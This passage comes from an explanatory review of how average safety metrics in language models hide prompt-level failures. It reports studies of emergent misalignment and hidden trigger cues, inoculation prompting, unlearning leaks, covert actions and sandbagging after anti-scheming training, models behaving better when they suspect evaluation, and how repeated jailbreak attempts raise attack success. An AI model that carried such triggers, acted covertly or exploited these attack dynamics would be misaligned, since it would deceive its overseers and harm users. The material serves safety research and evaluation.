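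For AI models, whether effects on individual prompts matter probably depends on who suffers the harm. The victims of a phishing campaign don't care which wording of a request produced the email, so what matters is the overall distribution. But harmful medical advice hurts the person who asked for it. If an intervention makes a model safer for people asking about depression and more dangerous for people asking about eating disorders, the prompts represent different people and Kallus's argument is persuasive. Prompt-level effects are also useful for diagnosis, whatever one thinks about fairness, because a method that makes a model behave worse on a third of prompts isn't working as its designers intended, even if its average looks good.

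### Measuring prompt-level effects in a model

A developer can run both versions of a model on the same prompt, so they can measure the correlation that Kallus could not observe. Athey and Imbens note that in an experiment on people, perfect rank correlation generally has no testable implications, and the variance of individual effects generally cannot be estimated consistently. An evaluator with a fixed list of prompts can estimate both the rank correlation and the variance.

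Noise makes it hard to tell whether an intervention made any particular prompt worse. Suppose an intervention lowers the harm probability of every prompt from 0.3 to 0.2, and the evaluator samples ten replies per prompt from each version. By chance, about 22% of prompts will produce more harmful replies after the intervention than before. The evaluator might conclude that the intervention made a fifth of prompts worse, although it helped on all of them equally. With 100 replies per prompt the share falls to about 4%, and with 1,000 it is practically zero.

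Looking only at the most extreme prompts makes the error larger. In the same example, the 10% of prompts with the largest measured increases will seem to have got worse by 0.24 on average, though the true effect on them is −0.1, the same as for every other prompt. Sorting by measured change selects prompts whose measurements happened to be too low before the intervention and too high after it.

Resampling corrects this. The evaluator uses one batch of replies to pick out the prompts that seem to have got worse, then draws a new batch from both versions on those prompts and measures the effect again. Luck in the first batch doesn't affect the second, so the new estimate is unbiased for the selected prompts. In the example it would be near −0.1, and the apparent damage would disappear. If some prompts really did get worse, the new estimate would still show the increase.

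The new estimate is also biased as a measure of the damage to the worst-affected tenth. A noisy first batch misses some prompts that belong in that group and includes others that don't, so the selected prompts are less badly affected than the real worst tenth. Kallus proves a similar result for his own method. If the estimated effects pick out the wrong group, the answer is still a valid bound, though a weaker one. On average, then, the first batch overstates the damage to the worst-affected tenth and the second understates it.

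An evaluator can also compare the old model with itself. If the unchanged model produces two batches of ten replies to each prompt, and each reply has a 0.3 probability of being harmful, the second batch will contain more harmful replies than the first on about 40% of the prompts by chance alone. The share of prompts that an intervention appears to make worse has to be compared with a baseline of this kind.

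To estimate how much the true effects vary, the evaluator can subtract the noise from the observed variance:

variance of true effects = variance of measured effects − average of [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n,

where n is the number of replies per prompt from each version. In the example, the noise term is (0.21 + 0.16)/10 = 0.037. The measured effects also have a variance of about 0.037, so nothing remains, which is correct because every prompt improved by the same amount. In practice the evaluator has to estimate p₀ and p₁ from the replies and divide by n − 1 instead of n to avoid a small bias.

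All of this is harder on live traffic. In an A/B test, which gives some users the old version and others the new one, each conversation happens only once, so we can't see how the other version would have responded. Bounds like Kallus's are then useful again. He considers them especially relevant to tests on online platforms, where average effects are often small and a change that helps on average may leave many users worse off.

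### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

Activation steering provides the clearest evidence that a language-model intervention can help on average but backfire on many individual inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made an early study of its effects on individual inputs. They noted that earlier work had mostly reported aggregate behaviour and suspected that this had led to over-optimistic claims.

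They studied a common method called Contrastive Activation Addition. It starts with multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a certain behaviour and the other doesn't. In one question, the model chooses between $10 now and $100 in a week, and choosing the $10 counts as short-sighted behaviour. The model processes each question once with each answer attached, and the steering vector is the average difference between the activations at the two answers.

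Tan and colleagues applied the method to 40 datasets, most of them from a collection covering personality traits, political and ethical views, and risky behaviour. They tested two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and Alibaba's Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question they measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The line slopes upwards if steering works as intended on that question and downwards if it has the opposite effect, in which case they call the question anti-steerable.

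Every behaviour tested had a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions. In some datasets, including the one on short-sighted rewards, the questions formed two clusters that responded differently to steering.

Part of the variation in how well steering worked had a trivial cause, the label on the desired answer. A model might respond strongly to steering when that label was B and weakly when it was A. Steering worked better towards B in a dataset about whether a model accepts changes to its goals, and better towards A in one about self-awareness. This happened even though the researchers had balanced the labels in the training data. In some datasets the labels accounted for much of the variation between questions, but in others most of it remained unexplained. Datasets that were easy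 to steer in one model tended to be easy in the other, which suggests that the unreliability isn't specific to one model.

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) asked whether better training prompts would help. Using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 of the multiple-choice datasets, they built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. The types differed in whether the answer was already filled in, whether an instruction encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and whether five worked examples came first. They built each vector from 250 training questions and tested it on 500 others.

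Every prompt type moved the model in the intended direction on average across all the datasets, but with each one, between 29% and 43% of the test questions moved the other way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. In the six datasets hardest to steer, about half of the questions moved the wrong way, and for some prompt types the average effect was also in the wrong direction. No prompt type was clearly better than the rest, although the vectors they produced often pointed in quite different directions.

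The researchers calculated these shares from scores read directly from the model rather than from sampled answers, so the noise described above hardly arises. But the measure counts every movement in the wrong direction, however small. If the logit difference falls from 5 to 4, the probability of the intended answer (out of the two) falls from 99.3% to 98.2%, and almost every sampled answer would be the same as before. The studies therefore show that steering often pushes a model the wrong way, but not how often it changes what a user would read. They also cover only one-word or one-letter answers from small models that are old by 2026 standards, and many of the behaviours tested are not harmful.

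### Predicting when steering will be unreliable

A steering vector is an average over training examples, so it can point the wrong way for some of them. If five training questions give differences of +1, +1, +1, −1 and −1 along some direction, the average is +0.2, which points the right way for three questions and the wrong way for two. If the test questions behave like the training questions, steering will backfire on 40% of them and still look helpful on average.

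Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in real activations. They measured directional agreement as the cosine similarity between each training question's activation difference and the steering vector. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. In the datasets that were hardest to steer, many individual differences were nearly at right angles to the steering vector meant to represent them.

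*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), the first author's master's thesis, which appeared online in 2026, develops this result. Directional agreement had a statistically significant correlation with the size of the effect and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way. So did how cleanly the activations for the two kinds of answer separate along the steering direction. For most datasets, about 150 questions were enough to produce a stable vector, so the unreliability did not come from too little training data. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple to represent the behaviour.

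Directional agreement is useful in practice because a developer can compute it from the training activations before testing the steered model. The thesis uses the same model and datasets as the earlier study, so it isn't an independent replication. The correlation also holds across datasets, so a developer can use it as a warning that a behaviour will be hard to steer reliably. To find out which prompts will get worse, the developer still has to measure prompt-level effects.

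### Choosing a direction for each input

One direction may not suit every input, so *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses several, without further training. The method works on selected attention heads, the components of a model that move information between tokens. For each head, it sorts the activations from good examples into clusters and does the same for the bad examples. It then pairs each bad cluster with a good one, choosing the pairing whose directions agree most with one another. For each new prompt, it picks a direction based on the prompt's activations. One variant uses the direction from the nearest cluster's pair, and another uses the direction that changes the meaning of the current activation least.

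The researchers tested six models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model that answers "I have no comment" to everything is never wrong. The better variant raised this score by 34.2% on average over the unsteered models. The best method that applies the same operation to every input raised it by 17.4%, though it scored higher than the better variant on two of the six models.

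Wang and colleagues needed a combined score because an intervention can make a model's answers more truthful but less informative. In one of their comparisons, which used Llama 2 7B, a standard method with a fixed direction raised the share of truthful answers from 93.7% to 95.7% but lowered the share of informative answers from 63.0% to 54.9%. They suggest that a single direction tends to push a chat model towards the kind of truthful answer it produces most easily, which is often a refusal.

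They also tested whether steering could make Llama 3 8B respond safely to malicious prompts. The share of safe responses was 74.0% without steering, 79.1% with the standard method and 84.7% with the nearest-cluster variant. A different technique, which steers with a feature found by a separately trained network, reached 91.7%, but it performed worse on TruthfulQA than the unsteered model.

These results are averages, so they don't show how many individual prompts got worse. Under the nearest-cluster variant, unsafe responses fell from 26.0% of prompts to 15.3%. By the bounds from earlier in this section, between 0% and 15.3% of prompts got worse. The share is 0% if every prompt with an unsafe response after steering already had one before, and 15.3% if steering fixed all of the original failures and every remaining failure is new. Matching the labels prompt by prompt would give the actual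 share. Until someone does that, the method's design is the only support for the claim that input-dependent steering reduces the number of prompts that get worse and doesn't only improve the average.

### Explanations that fail on particular inputs

Averages can also hide failures in explanations of how a model works. Interpretability researchers look for circuits, small subnetworks that are supposed to account for a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, they keep its activations as they are and replace those in the rest of the model with activations from a different input. If the circuit explains the behaviour, the model's output should stay much the same. Researchers have often counted a good average match across many inputs as success.

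In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso looked instead for the inputs on which three published circuits matched the full model worst. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, another picks a later year to end a date range, and the third fills in variable names in code documentation. For each input, they measured how far the circuit's predictions diverged from the full model's. The circuits for names and code documentation failed to match the full model on some ordinary inputs from the tasks they were meant to explain. If a developer tried to remove a harmful behaviour by disabling a circuit with the same flaw, the behaviour could remain on the inputs where other parts of the model produce it.

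## Why can lower average harm leave rare failures in place?

Safety training usually minimises an average, and rare failures can remain afterwards for at least three reasons. The training data may contain no examples of these failures. The model may learn to behave well only in contexts like those in the data. Or training may make a harmful reply less likely without removing the model's ability to produce it.

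### Failures missing from the training data

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss. The loss measures how far the model is from giving the replies in the training data. Suppose the data cover m kinds of situation. Write w₁ for the share of examples from situation 1, L₁ for the average loss on those examples, and so on. Training then lowers

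L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₘLₘ.

At each step, training moves the parameters a small distance against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The gradient has the same weights:

∇L = w₁∇L₁ + w₂∇L₂ + … + wₘ∇Lₘ.

A situation that makes up one example in 10,000 has a weight of 0.0001. A situation that is missing from the data has a weight of zero, so it contributes nothing. For a step of size s, the effect on any one situation j is approximately

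change in Lⱼ ≈ −s × [wⱼ|∇Lⱼ|² + the sum, over every other situation k, of wₖ(∇Lⱼ · ∇Lₖ)].

The term with wⱼ is the direct correction, and it vanishes if situation j is missing from the training data. The other terms are side effects of training on other situations, and only they can fix a failure that isn't in the data. If two situations need similar changes to the parameters, the product of their gradients is positive and training on one improves the other. If the product is zero, training on one doesn't affect the other. If it is negative, the model gets worse in the missing situation.

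Training is more likely to fix rare failures if the training data includes them. As the model gets the common cases right, their gradients shrink, and the rare cases make up a growing share of the total gradient. With enough training, the model may learn to handle the rare cases too.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely example of the coverage problem from Anthropic. Models there had learned to exploit flaws in how tasks were scored, and misbehaved in other ways as a result. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misbehaviour on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task rather than just answering a question. One would expect this if the chat examples gave no direct correction for agentic tasks, though the models may also have learned to treat chats as a special case.

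### Learning when to behave

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user have praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues) compared four ways to prevent this during fine-tuning. The best overall was to mix general examples into the training data, chosen by how much more probable they were under an aligned model than under a misaligned one.

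A simplified model shows what mixing might leave behind. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned reply are b + cz, where z is 1 if the prompt contains some cue, such as a request for code, and 0 if it doesn't. Here b is the model's general tendency and c is the extra tendency when the cue is present. Let p be the current probability of a misaligned reply, and let y be 1 if the reply in the training example is misaligned and 0 if it is good. The gradient of the standard loss is then

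p − y for b, and (p − y) × z for c.

Training on a good example without the cue lowers b, the model's general tendency to behave badly, but doesn't change c, the extra tendency when the cue is present. Training on a bad example with the cue raises both. Mixing the two kinds of example can therefore lower b while raising c, which makes the model safe in general but dangerous when the cue appears. If the good examples come after the bad ones, b falls and c stays at the level the bad examples raised it to.

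Dubiński and colleagues propose a similar explanation in words, and their experiments fit it fairly well. They tested three interventions: mixing good examples with bad ones, training on good examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. They asked each fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 100 times each, then asked them again with cues from the bad training data. The table gives results for the two interventions that add good examples.

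| Training data | Model | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | A fishing trip, in a question about boredom | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat replies | GPT-4o | Instruction to format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat replies | GPT-4.1 | Same instruction | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
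| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat replies | GPT-4o | Same instruction | About 0.04% | 0.41% |

Models trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code gave some misaligned answers when the prompt asked for a Python string. With 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions without that cue, but to 25.0% with it. When the cue was included, the models gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on topics unrelated to the training data.

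When GPT-4o was trained on insecure code without any good examples, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time on prompts that resembled coding tasks. The cue therefore multiplied the odds of misalignment by about 7, compared with at least 70 in the 20% mix. The exact cues may have differed, but the simplified model predicts this increase because mixing teaches the language model to tell the two contexts apart. Mixing did more than hide the problem, since it also lowered the misalignment rate with the cue from 65% to 22.3%.

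Training on good examples afterwards worked much better. The cue then raised the odds of misalignment by a factor of about 10, close to the original 7, as expected if c hardly changes. But the evidence for this remaining effect is weak, because it comes from few misaligned answers. If three models each answered eight questions 100 times, the 0.41% rate with the cue is about ten answers out of 2,400, compared with about one without it. GPT-4.1 and the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern.

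How much harm this would cause in use depends on how common the cue is. If a share q of prompts contain it, then

overall rate = q × (rate with cue) + (1 − q) × (rate without cue).

The standard questions don't include the cue, so q is zero. At a rate of 22.3%, the cue would add about 2.2 percentage points to the overall rate if it appeared in a tenth of prompts, and about 0.002 points if it appeared in one prompt in 10,000. Dubiński and colleagues did not measure q, and they chose their cues knowing what the bad data looked like. An instruction to write every answer as a Python string is probably rare. But stating that the user was a professional Python programmer also raised the rate, though by less, and many real users might mention that.

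### Inoculation prompts

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts. The developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every bad training example, then leaves it out when deploying the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, training should change the model's general character less.

Dubiński and colleagues first tried a related method, training models on requests for insecure code that have a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. GPT-4.1 trained this way gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question had a classroom framing. For GPT-4o trained on the same data, the figure was only 0.3%.

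The cues that triggered misaligned answers were harder to guess when training used true inoculation prompts. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under the "evil assistant" instruction gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The truth-seeking prompt did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Only the Hitler examples asked for a distinctive answer format. When asked their name in that format, the models answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them on the same data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This mostly worked. Without the instruction, four of the ten never claimed to be Hitler and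 three did so in at most 1% of replies. The later tests excluded one model in which inoculation had failed. When the instruction was restored, the inoculated models claimed to be Hitler almost every time, whereas models trained without inoculation never did so under that instruction. Some of the inoculated models also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

With a second inoculation prompt, by contrast, the persona came back only under instructions very close to the original, so the range of triggers seems to depend heavily on the developer's choice of wording.

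The remainder was often smaller with on-policy training, in which a model learns from replies it generated itself. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the exact inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own replies, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Prompts with a similar or opposite meaning no longer had any effect. On-policy training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B.

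Including the reasoning that led to each reply also helped. It cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the exact prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%, although including only the empty reasoning tags cut it to 6.3%. These results may partly explain why Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own reinforcement learning, which is probably on-policy and includes reasoning. However, Anthropic's tests did not restore the inoculation prompt, and Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

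### Containment without good examples

In the mixing experiments, the contrast between good and bad examples could have taught the models when to misbehave. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) tested whether that contrast is necessary by training three open models on bad medical advice alone. Every prompt asked the model to put its reply between start and end tags.

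| Model | Misaligned without the request for tags | Misaligned with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Adding good medical examples made little difference, so the contrast wasn't needed. The simplified model allows for this. Suppose a safe model starts with log-odds of −8, a risk of about 0.03%. Bad examples that all contain the cue raise b and c equally, say by 3.3 each. The risk is then about 0.9% without the cue and 20% with it.

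Containment was weaker for financial advice. Without the request for tags, the models still gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time, so an ordinary test would have caught the problem. These figures are also less precise than those for medicine. They are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that each was calculated from about 80 answers.

Saxena argues that the models respond to the meaning of the trigger. Two rephrased requests for tags still produced misaligned answers 11.2% and 10.0% of the time, about half the rate of the original. When he trained a model with the phrase "it looks like a duck", changing the phrase to "it quacks like a duck" raised the rate from 17.5% to 23.8%. But these variants share words with the originals as well as meaning. The Hitler experiment is evidence against his explanation, since an instruction with similar words but the opposite meaning also worked.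 *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which replaces the ordinary phrase with an invented token, likewise reports that negating the inoculation prompt often still brought out misaligned behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tests a possible explanation, that the prompts that restore the behaviour most strongly produce internal activations close to those under the inoculation prompt.

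If triggers depend on meaning, an evaluator who knows the topic of the bad data can write plausible ones, but if shared words are enough, triggers could include instructions that no one would think to check.

### When a change of prompt looks like a cure

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) raises a problem with how researchers measure such interventions. If every training example has the same system prompt and the test prompts don't, the model may tie everything it learns, including good traits, to that prompt. A test without the prompt will then find less of the bad trait, even if the prompt's content had no effect.

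Riché and Warncke repeated seven experiments from earlier studies and added training prompts unrelated to the trait being studied, such as a statement about how Venus spins. In five experiments, at least some of these irrelevant prompts suppressed traits that the model would otherwise have shown. In another they had the opposite effect, and the remaining experiment was inconclusive. In the insecure-code experiment, using a different neutral system prompt in testing than in training was enough to lower the measured misalignment significantly.

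They also reworded the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways, so that the model couldn't come to rely on a fixed phrase. This often restored the good traits, but in most experiments it also brought back some of the bad ones. Riché and Warncke think the change of prompt may account for part of the effect measured in earlier work, though they don't think those findings are wrong in direction. Their evidence is limited because they used relatively weak models and trained each version only once.

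An evaluator can check for this confound by training a comparison model with an irrelevant prompt. Suppose misalignment falls from 20% to 2% with an inoculation prompt and to 8% with an irrelevant one. Then the change of prompt alone could account for up to 12 points of the 18-point drop. The confound weakens the claim that inoculation removes misalignment, but supports the finding that the misalignment returns with the right cue.

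Some methods target the triggers directly. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the inoculation prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and reports that substantially fewer prompts bring out the bad trait without asking for it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) starts from an inoculated model and trains it to answer with the inoculation prompt as it does without the prompt. This gives the trigger a weight above zero in the gradient. It is a sensible fix if the developer wrote the trigger, but the developer would first have to find a trigger that came from unnoticed bad data.

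### Less likely, but still possible

Some failures need no special cue, because a language model converts its raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero. Training can lower the probability of a harmful token, but never to exactly zero, and its effect weakens as the probability falls. When the training example contains a different token, the gradient on the harmful token's score equals its current probability, so the gradient is a hundred times smaller at 0.1% than at 10%.

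Greedy tests can miss large leaks. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's probability of starting to reveal a secret from 90% to 40%, and the model starts a refusal the other 60% of the time. The greedy reply changes from the secret to a refusal, so the unlearning looks completely successful on the test. But a user who samples replies in the normal way will still get the secret about 40% of the time.

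*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) reports such leaks in a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model appeared to have forgotten it when tested with greedy replies. Scholten and colleagues sampled many replies to each question, counted those containing the correct keyword, and calculated an upper limit on the leak probability at 99% confidence. The limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions. They usually sampled 1,024 replies per question. With that many, the limit passes 10% once about 80 replies leak, so the measured leak rate on those questions was probably about 8% or more.

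At each step, the sampler chose only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, so these results didn't come from the far end of the distribution.

They also tested unlearning on facts about fictitious authors, scoring each reply by its overlap with the true answer. For two common unlearning methods, the average score of the sampled replies matched the greedy score, but individual replies varied considerably, so the greedy test missed the worst ones.

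To reduce this variation, Scholten and colleagues added a term to the training loss that concentrates probability on fewer replies to questions about material the model was meant to forget. They also set the temperature to zero whenever the model's confidence was high enough. These changes sharply reduced leaks in their tests. However, they only help if the most likely reply is safe, and the drop in leaks doesn't show that the knowledge is gone from the parameters.

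These experiments used models that are small and old by 2026 standards, and they kept the prompts fixed rather than searching for wordings that leak more. But the leakage depends less on unusual prompts than conditional misalignment does. Anyone who asks one of these questions at normal settings has a chance of getting the answer the model was meant to forget. We cannot tell from the study how often people would ask them.

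### Covert actions after anti-scheming training

Safety training has left rare failures in larger models too. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert actions before acting. Covert actions include secretly breaking a rule and deliberately doing badly on a test.

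Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, a roughly thirtyfold reduction in each model. But some of the remaining failures were serious.

An average of 0.4% could have any of the causes above. A similar small risk in every scenario would suggest that training had made covert actions less likely without removing them, while a few scenarios that fail every time would suggest a gap in the training data or a learned cue. As with harmful replies, evaluators would need to run the same scenarios repeatedly to tell these apart.

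The evaluators also could not easily remove cues that the models were being tested. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation, and when the researchers varied this awareness, covert actions were less common with it than without it. The rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher than 0.4%. It could also be lower, because the researchers designed the scenarios to give the models a reason to act covertly, and most everyday tasks don't.

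## What do repeated attempts do to a small failure rate?

An attacker whose first attempt fails can try again, and software makes it easy to try thousands of times. Evaluators measure the effect of repeated attempts with the attack success rate at k, the share of targets on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. At k = 1, this is the average success rate of a single attempt.

### From one attempt to many

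Suppose that every attempt on a given target succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging over the targets gives

attack success rate at k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k].

The average of p does not determine this figure, because p differs between targets. With two attempts, for example, the formula becomes

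attack success rate at 2 = 2m − m² − v,

where m is the mean of p and v is its variance. Two models with the same one-attempt rate can already differ at the second attempt, and each further attempt brings in a higher power of p.

The share of targets that give way at least once in k attempts depends on how successes are spread across targets as well as on the average success rate per attempt, because a second success on the same target adds nothing to the count. If successes cluster on a few weak targets, most of the extra attempts go to targets that have already given way or that hardly ever do. For a given average, the share is highest when every target is equally likely to give way on each attempt, and lowest when a few targets always give way and the rest never do. With an average of 1% and 100 attempts per target, it can be anywhere from 1% to 63%.

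The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe cases in between. It is a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and for a given mean, smaller parameters give a wider spread. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give the exact result for targets that follow it:

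E[(1 − p)^k] = Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + k)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. If α is 1, the right side simplifies to β/(β + k), so Beta(1, 99) gives 1 − 99/199, or about 50%, at 100 attempts. In the table, all three sets of targets have an average p of 1%.

| Spread of p | Median p | 99th percentile of p | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
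|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every target at 0.01 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.7% | 4.5% | 1% | 9.2% | 50% | 91% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.006% | 15% | 1% | 7.0% | 22% | 37% |

Even ten attempts per target separate the first two rows by less than half a percentage point.

When the chance p that an attempt succeeds differs between targets, each failure is evidence that the attacker has picked a hard target. If p follows a Beta(α, β) distribution across targets, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after j failures is α/(α + β + j). After 100 failures, this chance drops from 1% to 0.5% for Beta(1, 99) and to 0.09% for Beta(0.1, 9.9). If p is 1% for every target, the chance stays at 1% after any number of failures.

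### Interventions that change the spread

An intervention with no average effect can raise or lower the success rate at k attempts. Suppose an intervention changes the targets from the first row of the table to the third. The average stays at 1%, and the success rate at 100 attempts falls from 63% to 22%. But the 99th percentile of p rises from 1% to about 15%, so the weakest targets become much more vulnerable. The reverse change would raise the success rate at 100 attempts and make the weakest targets safer.

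The attack success rate at k is therefore a poor substitute for a worst-case measure, although people often read it as one. After many attempts, nearly all the weak targets have failed at least once, so the rate depends mostly on how many targets are very safe. It is roughly the share of targets whose probability p of failing on a single attempt is above 1/k.

Whether the wider spread is better depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs the answer to one particular request, and can't choose how well protected it is, will fail more often under the wider spread. It helps an attacker who would accept any of a thousand answers and knows which targets are weakest. On the weakest 1% of targets under Beta(0.1, 9.9), ten attempts produce a success at least 80% of the time, compared with under 10% when all targets are equally protected.

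Interventions A and B from the first section, which have the same average effect, also differ in how many prompts can still fail when attempts are repeated. A halved the risk on every prompt that had any, so all of those prompts can still fail. B eliminated the risk on all but the ten worst prompts, so only those ten can.

| Attempts per prompt | Before | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
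| 100 | 33% | 21% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 51% | 1% |

A barely helps against someone who tries every prompt 1,000 times. Halving a small p roughly doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs, and 1,000 is still more than enough. More generally, dividing every small p by ten has about the same effect as dividing the attacker's attempts by ten. B helps far more against this attacker, even though only A lowered the maximum. However, training seldom lowers a probability to exactly zero, so a real intervention resembling B would also become less effective given enough attempts.

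### Predicting many attempts from a few

Measuring the success rate at 1,000 attempts directly takes 1,000 attempts on every target, each with a reply to judge. Feng and colleagues, at the University of Rochester and Microsoft Research, propose a cheaper method called SABER, short for scaling-aware best-of-N estimation of risk. The evaluator makes a small number of attempts, n, on each target and counts the successes. A fitting program then finds the α and β that make the whole set of counts most probable. The last step extrapolates to a larger number, N:

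predicted rate at N = 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^α.

This follows from the exact formula, because for large N the share of targets that resist every attempt shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). Under Beta(0.1, 9.9), 78.3% of targets resist all 100 attempts. The predicted share for 1,000 attempts is 78.3% × 0.1^0.1, or 62.2%. The predicted success rate is therefore 37.8%, compared with an exact figure of 37.3%.

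A simpler method takes the observed success rate for each target as the true p and puts it into 1 − (1 − p)^N. This wrongly treats every target with no observed successes as permanently safe. If a target has p = 0.005, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, but at least one of 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed. SABER avoids this error by treating the counts as noisy and using all the targets to estimate how many such targets there are.

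Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests. They tested all twelve combinations of three kinds of attack, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. Feng and colleagues give SABER's average error as 1.25 in their introduction, but the twelve individual errors average 1.66.

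In one combination, the measured rate at 1,000 attempts was 75.2%. SABER predicted 74.3% and the simpler method predicted 63.4%. SABER's largest error was predicting 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. Its predictions were too low in nine of the twelve combinations, so a developer who relies on it should expect to underestimate the risk slightly. When SABER was given only 40 requests instead of 159, its average error rose to 2.9 points.

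The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict that one attack on Llama-3.1-8B would reach a 95% success rate at 466 attempts, and the true number was 484. For another attack on the same model, they predicted 382, and the true number was 320.

These tests leave out models with very low success rates, for which a developer would most want a prediction. In all twelve combinations, at least 72% of requests had succeeded within 1,000 attempts. The tests therefore don't show how well SABER would extrapolate from a success rate of 0.2%, where most requests would have no successes in a small test. The Beta distribution also assumes that every request eventually succeeds. If an intervention makes some requests impossible to answer, for example by removing the knowledge they depend on, the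 predictions may be too high.

To use SABER on an intervention, an evaluator has to fit the distribution separately before and after. Feng and colleagues stress that α and β describe one combination of targets, attack, model and judge, and an intervention changes the model. Suppose that the rate at 100 attempts falls from 60% to 40%, but α rises from 0.3 to 0.8. The predicted rate at 1,000 attempts then rises from 80% to 90%, so the intervention makes the model more vulnerable to an attacker who can make that many attempts.

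Feng and colleagues observed such a crossing between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that succeeded less often on a single attempt overtook the other at 15 attempts, and by 1,000 attempts its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the other, according to one of the judges. Rankings of attacks, and presumably of defences, can depend on how many attempts the evaluator uses to compare them.

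*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) shows more generally how the share of targets that have not yet failed shrinks over k attempts. It shrinks slowly, as a power of k, if some targets are almost perfectly safe, but exponentially if even the safest have a fixed chance of failing on each attempt.

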